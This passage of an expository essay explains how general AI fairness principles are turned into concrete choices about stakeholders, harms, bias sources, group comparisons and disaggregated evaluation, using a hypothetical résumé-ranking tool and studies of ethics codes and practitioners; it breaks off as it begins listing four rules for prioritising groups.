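# Turning AI fairness principles into decisions about groups, biases and stakeholders

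## The decisions inside a fairness principle

Fairness in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns whether AI systems treat individuals and groups justly. It became a subject of research and policy as employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies began using software that ranks, scores and sorts people. Many organisations that build or use such software now publish a fairness principle, a short general commitment that names no group, no kind of bias and no test. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* web page has a typical one: "AI systems should treat all people fairly."

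Few people would object to that sentence, but nobody can act on it as it stands. Practitioners (the engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers who build or run an AI product) first have to operationalise it, or turn it into decisions specific enough to carry out and check. The longer version in Microsoft's *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI* adds that systems should avoid affecting "similarly situated groups of people in different ways", but a practitioner must still decide whether a 28-year-old and a 58-year-old with the same job title are similarly situated.

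A principle is much less specific than a usable check. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, collected 382 questions from five existing frameworks for assessing AI risk. They merged and revised these into 245 questions in 26 categories, covering eight ethics principles, including fairness.

### From one sentence to eight decisions

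Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks résumés, and interviews the people at the top of the list. The firm that built the tool is its developer and the employer is its deployer. Anyone who wants to know whether the tool is fair has to decide:

1. which direct stakeholders to consider (applicants, or others too);
2. which characteristics to look at, such as sex, age, race, disability or dialect;
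3. which groups to compare within each characteristic, for instance where to divide the young from the old;
4. which harms to look for;
5. which sources of bias to look for;
6. which measure to use;
7. which data to apply it to;
8. what size of gap between groups is too large.

The term "direct stakeholder" comes from *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022). It covers the people who use or operate a system and anyone who could be directly affected by someone else's use of it, whether or not they chose to be. The customer who pays for the system may or may not be a direct stakeholder. Job applicants don't pay for a résumé-ranking tool or have a say in its purchase, but they are direct stakeholders because its rankings can keep them from getting an interview.

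Each decision narrows the later ones, but in practice people go through the list more than once. Madaio and colleagues led product teams through a similar series in workshops and had them return to the choice of measure throughout. A dispute over the measure can turn out to be a dispute over stakeholders. One team was building a fraud detection system for money transfers that would affect the people whose transfers it might wrongly flag, the companies running the transfer platforms, and government auditors. The fraud specialists wanted the strictest possible model, while the commercial side wanted a looser one that would not flag almost every client. The team could not define "good performance" until somebody had decided whose interests came first.

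Teams can record some of these decisions in the *Impact Assessment Template* that Microsoft (2022) released to the public. For each kind of harm, the template has a table with three empty columns, where the team fills in which stakeholders the system will affect, which demographic groups the team is prioritising, and how the system might affect each of them.

### Kinds of harm

A fairness-related harm is one that falls unequally on groups. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2022), a review of computing research up to July 2022, found firm agreement on three types.

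A system causes harms of allocation when it withholds opportunities, resources or information from some groups, in areas such as housing, jobs, credit or health care. In one well-known case, American health providers used software to pick patients for extra care. The software gave Black and white patients in comparable health different risk scores, so it recommended them for that care at very different rates.

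Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others. Researchers who tested five commercial speech-recognition systems found much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. Nobody in that case directly loses a job or a loan, but some speakers may have to put in more effort. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) includes in this type of harm the extra work some groups must do to get the same quality of service as everyone else.

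Harms of representation concern how a system portrays people, or fails to portray them. Shelby and colleagues cite a case of stereotyping in which an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. They also cite a case of erasure, in which a woman planning her wedding searched for lesbian weddings and kept finding straight ones.

One product can cause all three harms. A résumé tool might misread foreign qualifications, rank applicants with those qualifications lower, and describe a woman returning from parental leave as lacking commitment. The review also describes harms between individuals, such as harassment through technology, and harms to society, such as misinformation, though computing researchers agree less on how to define these two kinds.

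The choice of harm matters because it largely determines how teams can test for it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) sets product teams a separate goal for each of the three harms. For quality of service and allocation, teams must write down the largest difference between groups that they will accept. For stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs, they must write an evaluation plan, with no such limit, and Microsoft concedes that methods for reducing these harms are less advanced. Naming the harm also matters because a vague label such as "algorithmic bias" can hide how serious the consequences are and who bears them. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of how image generators misrepresent cultures, takes this point from earlier work on language technology.

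### Sources of bias

"Bias" has several meanings, and some of them are harmless. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026) warns lawyers that AI systems often depend on some kind of bias to produce a useful result. In statistics, the word means systematic error, where measurements miss the true value in the same direction each time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers that meaning too narrow for AI. Its Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes three sources of bias.

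Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures and practices that favour some groups and disadvantage others. It can arise without conscious prejudice if the majority follows the existing rules. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recalls a famous example from hiring. In 2018 it emerged that a résumé-ranking model at Amazon had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The word is not a measure of ability, but a model learns to penalise it when the past decisions it is trained on were biased against women.

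Statistical and computational bias comes from data and calculation, typically when a sample does not represent the population or when a model is applied to cases unlike those in its training data. NIST gives the example of software trained on a dataset with too few people of a particular gender or ethnic group. A résumé tool trained on data with hardly any applicants over 50 might rank them badly, even at a firm that had always treated them well.

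Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who build or use a system. NIST gives the example of authorities who treat a person's neighbourhood as a sign of likely guilt. In recruitment, a manager might stop reading résumés because the system has already ranked them.

These distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one source of bias may do nothing about another. More data on older applicants would help a tool that had seen too few of them, but extra records from the same hiring practice would not have helped Amazon. A model that perfectly predicted whom a firm would have hired would have no statistical error, yet it would reproduce whatever discrimination the firm had practised.

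Deleting the sensitive characteristic is another remedy that often fails. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that other variables act as proxies, carrying information about the deleted characteristic. A postcode can indicate race, and a school or hobby can indicate gender. On a résumé, the year of graduation indicates age nearly as well as a date of birth.

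### Measuring groups separately

The standard method for finding such differences is disaggregated evaluation, which measures a system's performance separately for each group instead of only on average. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, show why the average is not enough. If a test set has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, a system with 100% accuracy for A and zero for B still scores 90% overall.

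A fairness principle is simple, but designing an evaluation around it requires decisions about which groups to compare and which errors to measure. Some characteristics, such as race and gender, are social categories that people define differently in different places. Others, such as skin tone, are visible but may not be a good guide to those categories. The choice of measure depends on whom an error harms. When a face-recognition system controls an office door, wrongly admitting someone may harm the employer, who could lose property, while wrongly refusing an employee harms that employee. An evaluator who counts only one type of error will miss a disparity in the other.

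Even comparing error rates between groups involves a choice between absolute and relative differences. Barocas and colleagues imagine a system that wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The absolute difference is nine percentage points, which may sound tolerable, but non-binary people are ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected.

The usual starting point for a system that hands out opportunities is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome.

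### One tool, two verdicts

Say the résumé tool receives 1,000 applications and selects 300. An analyst sorts the applicants first by sex and then by age.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Under 40 | 700 | 245 | 35% |
| 40 or over | 300 | 55 | 18.3% |

Both comparisons use the same 300 applicants. An employer who checks only sex finds no difference and can report that the tool treats applicants equally. An employer who checks age finds that older applicants succeed at little more than half the rate of younger ones (an impact ratio of 0.52, in US discrimination law). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap of 16.7 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, the typical size of a random fluctuation in such a comparison. The same percentages in a pool of 100 applicants would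 be much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten.

A team that chooses age as a characteristic can still miss a problem if its age bands are too broad. Madaio and colleagues give under 18, 18 to 65, and over 65 as an example of how a team might divide age. Nearly all job applicants would fall into the middle band, so the team would not see differences between 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds.

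The measure can change the verdict too. Equal selection rates satisfy the definition of fairness known as demographic parity. Danesi and colleagues set beside it another common definition, equality of opportunity, which compares only people who merit the favourable outcome. In symbols, with *A* for the group, *Y* = 1 for a qualified applicant and *Ŷ* = 1 for a selected one, it requires

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1).

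Suppose that 490 of the younger applicants and 110 of the older ones were qualified, and that the tool selected only qualified people. It then selected 245 of the 490 and 55 of the 110, or 50% each. The age gap disappears when only qualified applicants are compared, even though the tool's decisions are the same. Whether this shows that the tool is unbiased depends on who recorded so few older applicants as qualified, and how. If the record consists of past managers' ratings, it may contain the bias the analyst is looking for. Barocas and colleagues warn that when discrimination has distorted such labels to an unknown degree, the results of an evaluation are meaningless, however careful its design.

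Another decision is which data to use. The table uses the outcomes of real applicants, who differ in many ways besides age. The alternative is to invent applicants who differ in only one way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models pairs of profiles for real job postings, 24,024 pairs for each model. The two profiles in a pair matched in education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The only 2023 model favoured the White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of the Black names. In a second comparison, by gender, the 2023 model favoured men and most of the later ones favoured women.

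This design isolates the effect of a name far better than a table of selection rates could, but it tests something narrower. A tool might treat every matched pair alike and still select older applicants at half the rate of younger ones, for example because it scores recent qualifications more highly. Since the two profiles in each pair had the same age, the experiment gives no information about age discrimination. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. A vendor facing similar claims could repeat their audit faithfully and learn nothing about whether its software discriminates by age.

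Evidence on age from another kind of test would not fill this gap. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten models rated statements about whether organisations gain more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine leaned towards older workers. How a model rates such statements may be a poor guide to how it would rank résumés.

Microsoft's Standard requires teams to set a maximum difference, absolute or relative, between the rates at which a system allocates opportunities to different groups, but it suggests no figure. The résumé tool would pass on age under a limit of 20 percentage points, but it would fail if every group had to reach at least three-quarters of the highest rate.

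### Whose treatment counts

All these calculations check fairness to the applicants, which was also a choice. Under its fairness principle, Microsoft includes a question about allocating opportunities in ways "that are fair to the humans who use it". Read literally, the humans who use a résumé tool are the recruiters, but the company's Standard covers people whom a system affects as well as its users.

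Recruiters also have a stake. If the tool works badly with screen-reading software, a blind recruiter gets a worse service than colleagues do, and a table of applicants won't show this. Current staff may have a stake too, because the tool may have learned from their careers what a good employee looks like, and it may be used to assess them when they apply for promotion.

People who never saw the advertisement are the hardest case. The table leaves them out because a selection rate counts only those who applied. Suppose 2,000 people in the area could do the job, 1,000 of them under 40 and 1,000 aged 40 or over, and the employer advertised mostly where younger people would look. As a share of everyone who could have applied, the selection rates are 24.5% for the younger group and 5.5% for the older group. The younger group's rate is now more than four times the older group's, compared with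 about twice among applicants.

Shelby and colleagues would recognise a harm here, because they count it as a lost opportunity when advertisers use race to decide who sees a housing advertisement. Schwartz and colleagues also observe that an AI system can hurt people it makes no decision about, for example by helping a seller overcharge them. The developer of the résumé tool could fairly reply that the tool did not place the advertisement, and that its fairness should be judged on the applications it received. Both positions are compatible with the sentence "AI systems should treat all people fairly".

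Somebody therefore has to choose, and people mainly disagree about who should do it and on what basis. It could be the team that knows the product, the organisation accountable for it, the legislators and courts that define discrimination, or the people the system affects. Some critics think nobody should make this choice, because they believe that comparing outcomes between groups is the wrong way to judge fairness.

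## Why ethics codes leave these decisions open

Ethics codes, whether an organisation's own or its profession's, don't specify which groups to compare or which biases to look for. If they did, there would be little left to argue about. Critics of these codes think that even better drafting couldn't make a principle specify these choices.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, most of them published after 2016. Justice or fairness appeared in 68, more than any other principle except transparency. This agreement is looser than it looks, because the researchers counted more than a dozen related terms under this heading, including diversity, accessibility and redress. In some documents fairness meant removing bias from data, while in others it meant letting people appeal against decisions or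 ensuring that everyone shares in the benefits of AI. Companies mentioned discrimination less often than fairness or bias, and public bodies were especially concerned with AI's effect on jobs.

For the résumé-ranking tool, these tasks would fall to different people. An engineer could rebalance the training data and the employer could set up an appeals process, but neither could do much about total employment. The documents were no clearer about who should act. Some held developers responsible for what AI does, and others named designers, "institutions" or "industry". Only three of the 84 specifically addressed developers or designers outside the issuing organisation, and 13 specified no audience at all.

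Jobin and colleagues describe the codes of 2019, mainly those of rich countries. Of these codes, 34 came from the United States and Britain, and none came from an individual African or South American country. A survey of today's codes might find more detail, but there are deeper reasons to doubt that a code could settle the choice.

### One word, several tests

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, calls fairness an "essentially contested concept", a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in the 1950s. People can sincerely and rationally interpret such a concept in conflicting ways because their interpretations rest on wider political and philosophical beliefs. For example, one manager may believe that a fair employer hires whoever is best qualified today, while another may believe that it also makes up for the years when firms turned older people away.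 Both managers could sign the same fairness principle, and more facts about the applicants would not settle their disagreement.

The disagreement carries over into mathematics. Sahlgren (2024), in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, sets out three families of formal fairness criteria. Statistical criteria compare groups, as selection rates do. Under counterfactual criteria, a person's result must stay the same when the sensitive characteristic changes, so that for every individual *i*

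*Ŷ*ᵢ(*A* = 0) = *Ŷ*ᵢ(*A* = 1).

Under similarity-based criteria, people who are alike in the relevant respects must receive similar results.

Suppose the résumé tool is not given applicants' ages but favours recent qualifications, and so selects older applicants less often. It fails a comparison of selection rates, but it passes the simplest version of the counterfactual criterion, which changes only the recorded age. Whether it meets the similarity criterion depends on whether a nursing diploma from 1995 counts as similar to one from 2022, which is the original question. A code that requires only fairness gives no reason to prefer one of these tests.

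Sahlgren connects the problem with a debate in political philosophy. John Rawls distinguished between ideal and nonideal theory. Ideal theory works out principles of justice for a society where people comply with them and conditions are favourable, while nonideal theory deals with actual, unjust societies. Critics argue that an ideal gives limited guidance where injustice already exists. For instance, a general principle does not help an analyst decide how far to trust past managers' ratings in a labour market with a history of age discrimination. Sahlgren still finds ideals useful and regards the two kinds of theory as complementary.

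### Agreement that hides disagreement

Vague wording makes a principle easier to adopt. The two managers can agree on it because it omits the point they disagree on, and they may not discover this until someone has to choose a test. Mittelstadt therefore warns against mistaking a compromise over wording for a real consensus. Support for a principle does not automatically extend to the rules derived from it. Even if everyone in a firm accepts that its tools should be fair, the firm still needs a separate justification for a rule to compare applicants under and over 40.

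Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, found such differences over one principle within one organisation. They interviewed 21 people at CSIRO, mostly scientists and engineers, about the Australian government's eight voluntary AI principles. The fairness principle asks for systems that are inclusive and accessible and that avoid "unfair discrimination against individuals or groups". One interviewee understood this as training models on diverse data. Another suggested removing identifying information and thought the people who bear a system's costs should receive its benefits. A third was unsure what role fairness had in a system that makes no decisions directly affecting people.

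Fairness came up in only 10 of the 21 interviews, while reliability and safety came up in 19. The interviewers had asked people to start with the three or four principles most relevant to their work, so this may only mean that many of them had more pressing concerns.

The interviews also show how much these decisions depend on context. One participant explained that medical researchers often have to exclude people from a study to detect an effect before checking whether it holds for other groups. The same participant thought a system for assessing loan applications had to work the same way for every population. Restricting a dataset to one ethnic group might therefore be reasonable in medical research but alarming in lending. The groups at risk from a résumé tool may also vary by employer. A warehouse's lifting requirements might rule out disabled applicants who could do most of the job,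 while a software firm's preference for recent training might count against older applicants. A code that covers both employers has to either leave the groups unspecified or list so many that someone must still choose among them.

Codes also tend to recognise several parties' interests without ranking them. Among the documents Jobin and colleagues read, those from companies tended to stress benefits to customers. Others listed "everyone", "society", the planet or even "all sentient creatures" as beneficiaries of AI. The documents gave no clear guidance on which principle should come first when principles conflict, for example when a team wants more data about people to correct a bias and those people want more control over their data.

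An employer using the résumé tool may want a shortlist quickly, while applicants want proper consideration and the developer wants to keep the employer's business. A rule that put the public first would help with some conflicts between the employer and the applicants, but not with one between younger and older applicants, who are equally members of the public.

### The comparison with medicine

By 2019, many AI ethics codes had converged on principles resembling the four classic ones in medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. These principles looked promising for AI because medicine had used them with some success. Mittelstadt's main argument is that they worked in medicine because of institutional conditions that AI development lacks.

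Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. The company that builds the résumé tool has its main duties to its shareholders, its customer is the employer, and it has no contract with the applicant. Balancing different interests can be cooperative in medicine, but Mittelstadt expects it to be competitive in AI.

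Medicine has also had a long time to work out its duties in detail, often after scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people. The Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The American Medical Association has been revising its code since 1847, which now covers a wide range of practices and technologies. Mittelstadt finds the codes for software engineers short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers also come from many professions and may never learn how their decisions affected anyone.

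Even doctors seldom reason directly from high-level principles when they treat patients. They rely on hospital policies and precedents, and ethics committees help with difficult cases. AI developers had no proven equivalent. Researchers had tried methods for bringing values into design, but mainly in universities. Those methods brought stakeholders and ethical questions into the design process but did not determine what the finished product should do.

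The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose their licence to practise, and the patient can sue. The two largest professional associations in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), can do little more than expel a member, who can then keep working.

Medicine faces financial pressures too, since hospitals have budgets and private companies develop many new treatments. Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation prevents these pressures from overriding patients' interests. This attributes much of medicine's success to regulation, and it is the part of the argument that has dated most, because the European Union has since adopted its AI Act. The lack of a "patient" is harder to remedy, because a law can give applicants rights without making them the people the developer works for.

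Mittelstadt claims only that principles *alone* are not enough. The paper recommends binding accountability, case studies of real products that could serve as precedents, and licences for developers of high-risk systems. It also recommends examining the ethics of companies as well as individual developers, and treating ethical disagreement as normal. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

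### A test of a professional code

Researchers can test whether a code changes what people decide. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked participants to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The control group read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other group read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

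Everyone then considered 11 short dilemmas, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers based seven dilemmas on questions that programmers had posted in an online forum and adapted the other four from an earlier study of corporate codes. In one, a developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Among the students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 in the control group. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, among students or professionals.

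The experiment is limited evidence against codes because it could have missed a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a gap on a closely divided question would have to be nearly 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. On a dilemma about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 46% of the control group. That 13-point gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real effect of the code.

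The control group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding a code's text to that statement. Participants reported what they would do in hypothetical situations, and none of the topics taken from the forum was discrimination. In a press release from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill still called maintaining the code "an admirable thing for ACM to do".

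Students who recognised a real scandal did answer differently. In one dilemma, modelled on Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, participants could choose to write software to evade a test. None of the 19 students who recognised the scandal chose to write it, while 12 of the other 44 did. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so this doesn't show that hearing about the scandal changed anyone's mind. But the result fits Mittelstadt's account of how the medical profession learned its duties from particular failures.

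Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. Several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may help explain the difference. In it, merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

### What practitioners report

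Researchers who study AI practitioners seldom run experiments. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related concerns, published between 2019 and August 2025. Only two used controlled experiments. Most used interviews (106 studies, with an average of 27 participants), while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Some studies combined methods.

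More than 100 of the papers reported that practitioners' tools, policies and guidelines were too abstract or poorly fitted to their work. One was a 2024 survey by Jacques Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their organisations struggled to apply guidelines from large technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of building a system.

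Most fairness software helps evaluate a model's outputs, and much less of it helps with earlier work such as exploring the data or choosing the model's features. Practitioners' needs also varied by industry. Those in finance had to work with their sector's own definitions of discrimination and with limits on collecting demographic data, while those in journalism worried about editorial integrity.

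More specific guidance would solve only part of the problem. More than 120 papers reported that practitioners, including some whose job was responsible AI, lacked the necessary expertise or training. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to justify their model. Even a toolkit with many precise tests can leave open which one is appropriate. More than 120 papers also reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development.

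The review is good evidence that these complaints are widespread and persistent, because practitioners in different roles and companies made them throughout the period. But the number of papers reporting a problem is a poor guide to how many practitioners have it or how much harm it does. A paper may report a complaint that only a few of its participants made, and people who agree to an interview about responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues do. Interviews also cannot establish whether a more specific guideline would have produced a fairer system. Researchers would have to compare similar teams working with and without one.

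The review's coverage is also uneven. Only nine papers had participants from Asia, and most of the reviewed papers studied older predictive systems, so the findings may not apply to generative AI. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of papers with participants from the United States, about 80% and 38%. They began their search with 45 papers they already knew, and all nine researchers had written studies that met the inclusion criteria. They also searched databases and followed citations, but the collection may still overrepresent their own research community.

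### What principles can still do

Defenders of principles can reply that a published principle is useful even if it does not settle the choice. It can put fairness on the agenda, help a manager justify spending money on it, and give employees grounds for objecting. *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* concedes that principles are a poor starting point for detailed rules, but argues that they are valuable because they influence a profession's culture. The preamble to ACM and IEEE-CS's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* similarly gives aspirations and details separate roles. It warns that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty", while details without aspirations can become "legalistic and tedious".

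The evidence is strongest on how fairness gets onto the agenda. In many of the studies from 2019 to 2022 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, developers had not considered fairness relevant to their work until researchers asked about it. Fairness testing, where it happened, usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a public incident. In studies published after 2023, many practitioners described established testing procedures, and more companies had formal policies, internal audits and specialist staff.

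Most of these comparisons involve different people at different times, so some of the difference could come from who took part. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

Published principles are only one possible cause of the change. Practitioners in the United States and Britain often first took notice when their companies introduced internal policies, while those in continental Europe more often mentioned data protection law. In Australia, several studies found that the government's AI principles had made practitioners more aware of fairness and other concerns. Sanderson and colleagues' interviewees interpreted these same principles in very different ways, so a principle can get people thinking about fairness without getting them to agree on what it means.

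The claim about budgets has less support. Across the studies, practitioners suggested four main ways to persuade their leaders to back this work: make it less laborious, stress long-term profit and reputation, point to demand from users, or cite regulation. Citing the company's own principles is not among them, although a public commitment to fairness could strengthen the argument from reputation.

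There is even less direct evidence that principles help staff to object. McNamara and colleagues say that one benefit of a code is that it gives employees a reason to refuse unethical work, but their experiment did not test this. Mittelstadt sees some hope in protests by Google employees, but adds that people who put the public interest before their company's often suffer serious personal consequences. An engineer who thought the résumé tool was unfair to older applicants could cite the company's fairness principle to get a meeting with management, but management could sincerely reply that the tool already complies because it selects men and women at the same rate.

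## The view that each product team should choose

If a principle leaves these choices open, the people who build the product are the obvious ones to make them. They know its components, how these fit together and what customers will use it for. Barocas and colleagues add that a team can test its system before release, when it can still prevent harm. Outsiders usually have to wait until the system is on sale, and even then most can only feed it inputs and look at the outputs.

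Products also differ in whom they put at risk. A chatbot might insult people of one religion or misunderstand speakers of one dialect. A fraud detector might block transfers by migrants who send money home in irregular amounts. A list of groups covering both products would make each team check groups that its own product hardly affects, and a shorter one would miss some people at risk. Smith (2025) makes a similar point in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, a doctoral dissertation on recommender systems. Software that recommends jobs and software that recommends books might use much the same fairness metric, yet raise very different questions about what is fair.

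Sometimes only the people who watch a system fail can see what is wrong. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) quotes an AI engineer in Ecuador whose team had a dataset from the United States and a model that kept making mistakes with Black people in Ecuador. The company now has its own staff to create and label data. An instruction from outside the team to "check race" might not have revealed that American data was a poor match for Black Ecuadorians.

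A team can have this knowledge and still not use it on behalf of the people at risk. Barocas and colleagues also see advantages in evaluation by outsiders, who may notice disparities that a team overlooks and whose results may be more credible. Many of the best-known evaluations came from journalists and academics, though this may be partly because companies seldom publish their own.

### Eleven choices

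Barocas and colleagues divide the design of a disaggregated evaluation into eleven choices. The team building the résumé-ranking tool could make these choices as follows.

The team first chooses the goal of its evaluation. It may want to know whether a gap between groups exists, or what causes it. It may study people the tool has already ranked, or try to predict how the tool will treat future applicants. The team also has to choose between a confirmatory and an exploratory evaluation. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance, such as that the tool ranks applicants over 40 below equally qualified younger ones, and has to rule out other explanations for any gap. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible problems for later work to confirm. Ruling out other explanations is so difficult that Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known evaluations as exploratory.

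The next two choices are who will run the evaluation and when. A team can work alone, or give outsiders access before release to combine its own knowledge with their independence.

Fourth, the team chooses which part of the system to test. Suppose one component of the résumé tool extracts skills and dates from each document and another ranks the results. A test of the whole tool shows who loses interviews, while a test of one component may show why. A well-designed test of a whole system can sometimes reveal the cause too. One study found that speech-recognition systems made more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers, even when both said the same words. Word choice could not explain that gap, so the fault probably lay in how the systems modelled sounds. But testing one component can hide failures in an earlier one. If evaluators test a face-identification system only on photographs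 in which software has already detected a face, they miss everyone whose face the software failed to detect. The résumé team would make the same mistake if it tested the ranking only on résumés that the tool had read successfully.

Fifth, the evaluation can take place in a laboratory or in real use. Evaluating in real use costs more, but it includes what people do with the system's output. For example, a recruiter who overrides the ranking, or never looks past the first page, changes who gets an interview.

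The sixth choice is which characteristics and groups to compare. Barocas and colleagues recommend including intersectional groups, those defined by a combination of characteristics. Gender Shades tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made more errors with darker-skinned women than with women overall or darker-skinned people overall, so separate checks on gender and skin tone would have understated the problem. But each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations, so testing 200 résumés for each would require 6,000.

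Seventh, the team decides how to handle other factors that affect performance. It can use data that resembles real use, with whatever mix of factors it contains, hold a factor constant, or test a range of values. Holding a factor constant can hide a gap between groups. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light will miss that gap. If the résumé team compared only applicants with recent diplomas, it might find no difference by age, because it had removed the older applicants whom the tool ranks badly.

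The eighth choice is where to get data. A team can reuse an existing dataset, gather material from the web, take records from the system's own setting, or collect new data directly from people. Gender Shades examined two existing datasets and found that darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one and 4.4% of the other, so it built a new one from official photographs of parliamentarians in three African and three European countries. Collecting data directly gives a team the most control, since the team can ask people which groups they belong to, obtain their consent and pay them, but perhaps only well-funded teams can afford it.

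The ninth item is the measure of performance. How the team reports it also matters, because readers pay little attention to differences between numbers close to 100. If a tool's rate of correct acceptances falls from 99% to 98%, the change looks trivial, but the tool now wrongly rejects twice as many people. Reporting the error rate makes this easier to see.

The tenth choice is the method of analysis. A simple comparison of averages ignores chance, so the team should use statistical methods that account for uncertainty. No method can easily separate two factors that always occur together. If everyone who wears glasses in a set of photographs also sits in poor light, an analyst cannot tell whether the glasses or the light causes the errors.

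Finally, the team decides how much to publish. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica evaluated COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica released its data and code, which other researchers used to examine its conclusions. Companies that test their own products often disclose nothing.

A team that works through these steps will know what it has to decide but will get little help deciding. Barocas and colleagues observe that evaluators often pick groups that are already disadvantaged, because a further gap may compound an existing injustice. They do not say how a team should identify those groups, or how it should choose when it can check only a few.

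### A trial with product teams

Madaio and colleagues tried an adapted version of the procedure with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Two of the five researchers, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, had also helped write the original procedure. The researchers first interviewed a product or program manager from each team for 30 to 60 minutes. They then held two 90-minute workshops with each team, two to six weeks apart, in which several team members designed an evaluation of their product.

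Seven teams completed both phases. Their products identified skills in résumés, predicted text, ran a chatbot, summarised documents, summarised meetings, grouped similar texts and detected fraud. The other three teams, which worked on text prediction, security threats and speech recognition, took part only in the interviews.

A researcher led each workshop and had settled some of the eleven choices beforehand, such as who would design the evaluation. The teams decided what good performance meant, which uses and places to consider, which stakeholders and groups to focus on, what data they would need and how they would judge the results. The researchers encouraged them to continue between workshops, but none had discussed the first workshop's topics by the time they returned, though some had other fairness work under way.

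On technical matters, some teams had the knowledge that the case for team choice relies on. One of the text-prediction teams normally judged its product by how often people accepted its suggestions. A member said that "usage is not a success metric", because people may accept a suggestion that doesn't achieve what they wanted. The team had invented new measures of the quality of the output and of how catastrophic its failures were. An outsider who knew only the standard measure could easily have missed its shortcomings.

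The teams knew much less about the people their products affected. They usually consulted customers and users but not other direct stakeholders, and many spoke to users only to get feedback on a finished system. Participants were aware of this, and several wanted to work with specialists or with people who had relevant experience, such as speakers of underrepresented dialects. Without such help, participants suggested relying on their colleagues' experiences and identities. One manager admitted that the problems the team found were "very much guided by the perspectives of the people on the team".

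Three of the seven teams also considered using data from their own members or other employees. Privacy rules made it hard to collect demographic information from users, and some customer contracts would have needed substantial changes to allow it. A scientist on one of these teams noted that employee data would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us". A software firm that tested a résumé tool on its own employees' résumés would learn little about how well the tool works for a 55-year-old applying for a warehouse job.

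### Four ways to rank the groups

Every team in the workshops named more stakeholders than a single evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked how the teams would set priorities. This question produced more debate than any other part of the workshops. Participants proposed four rules of thumb.

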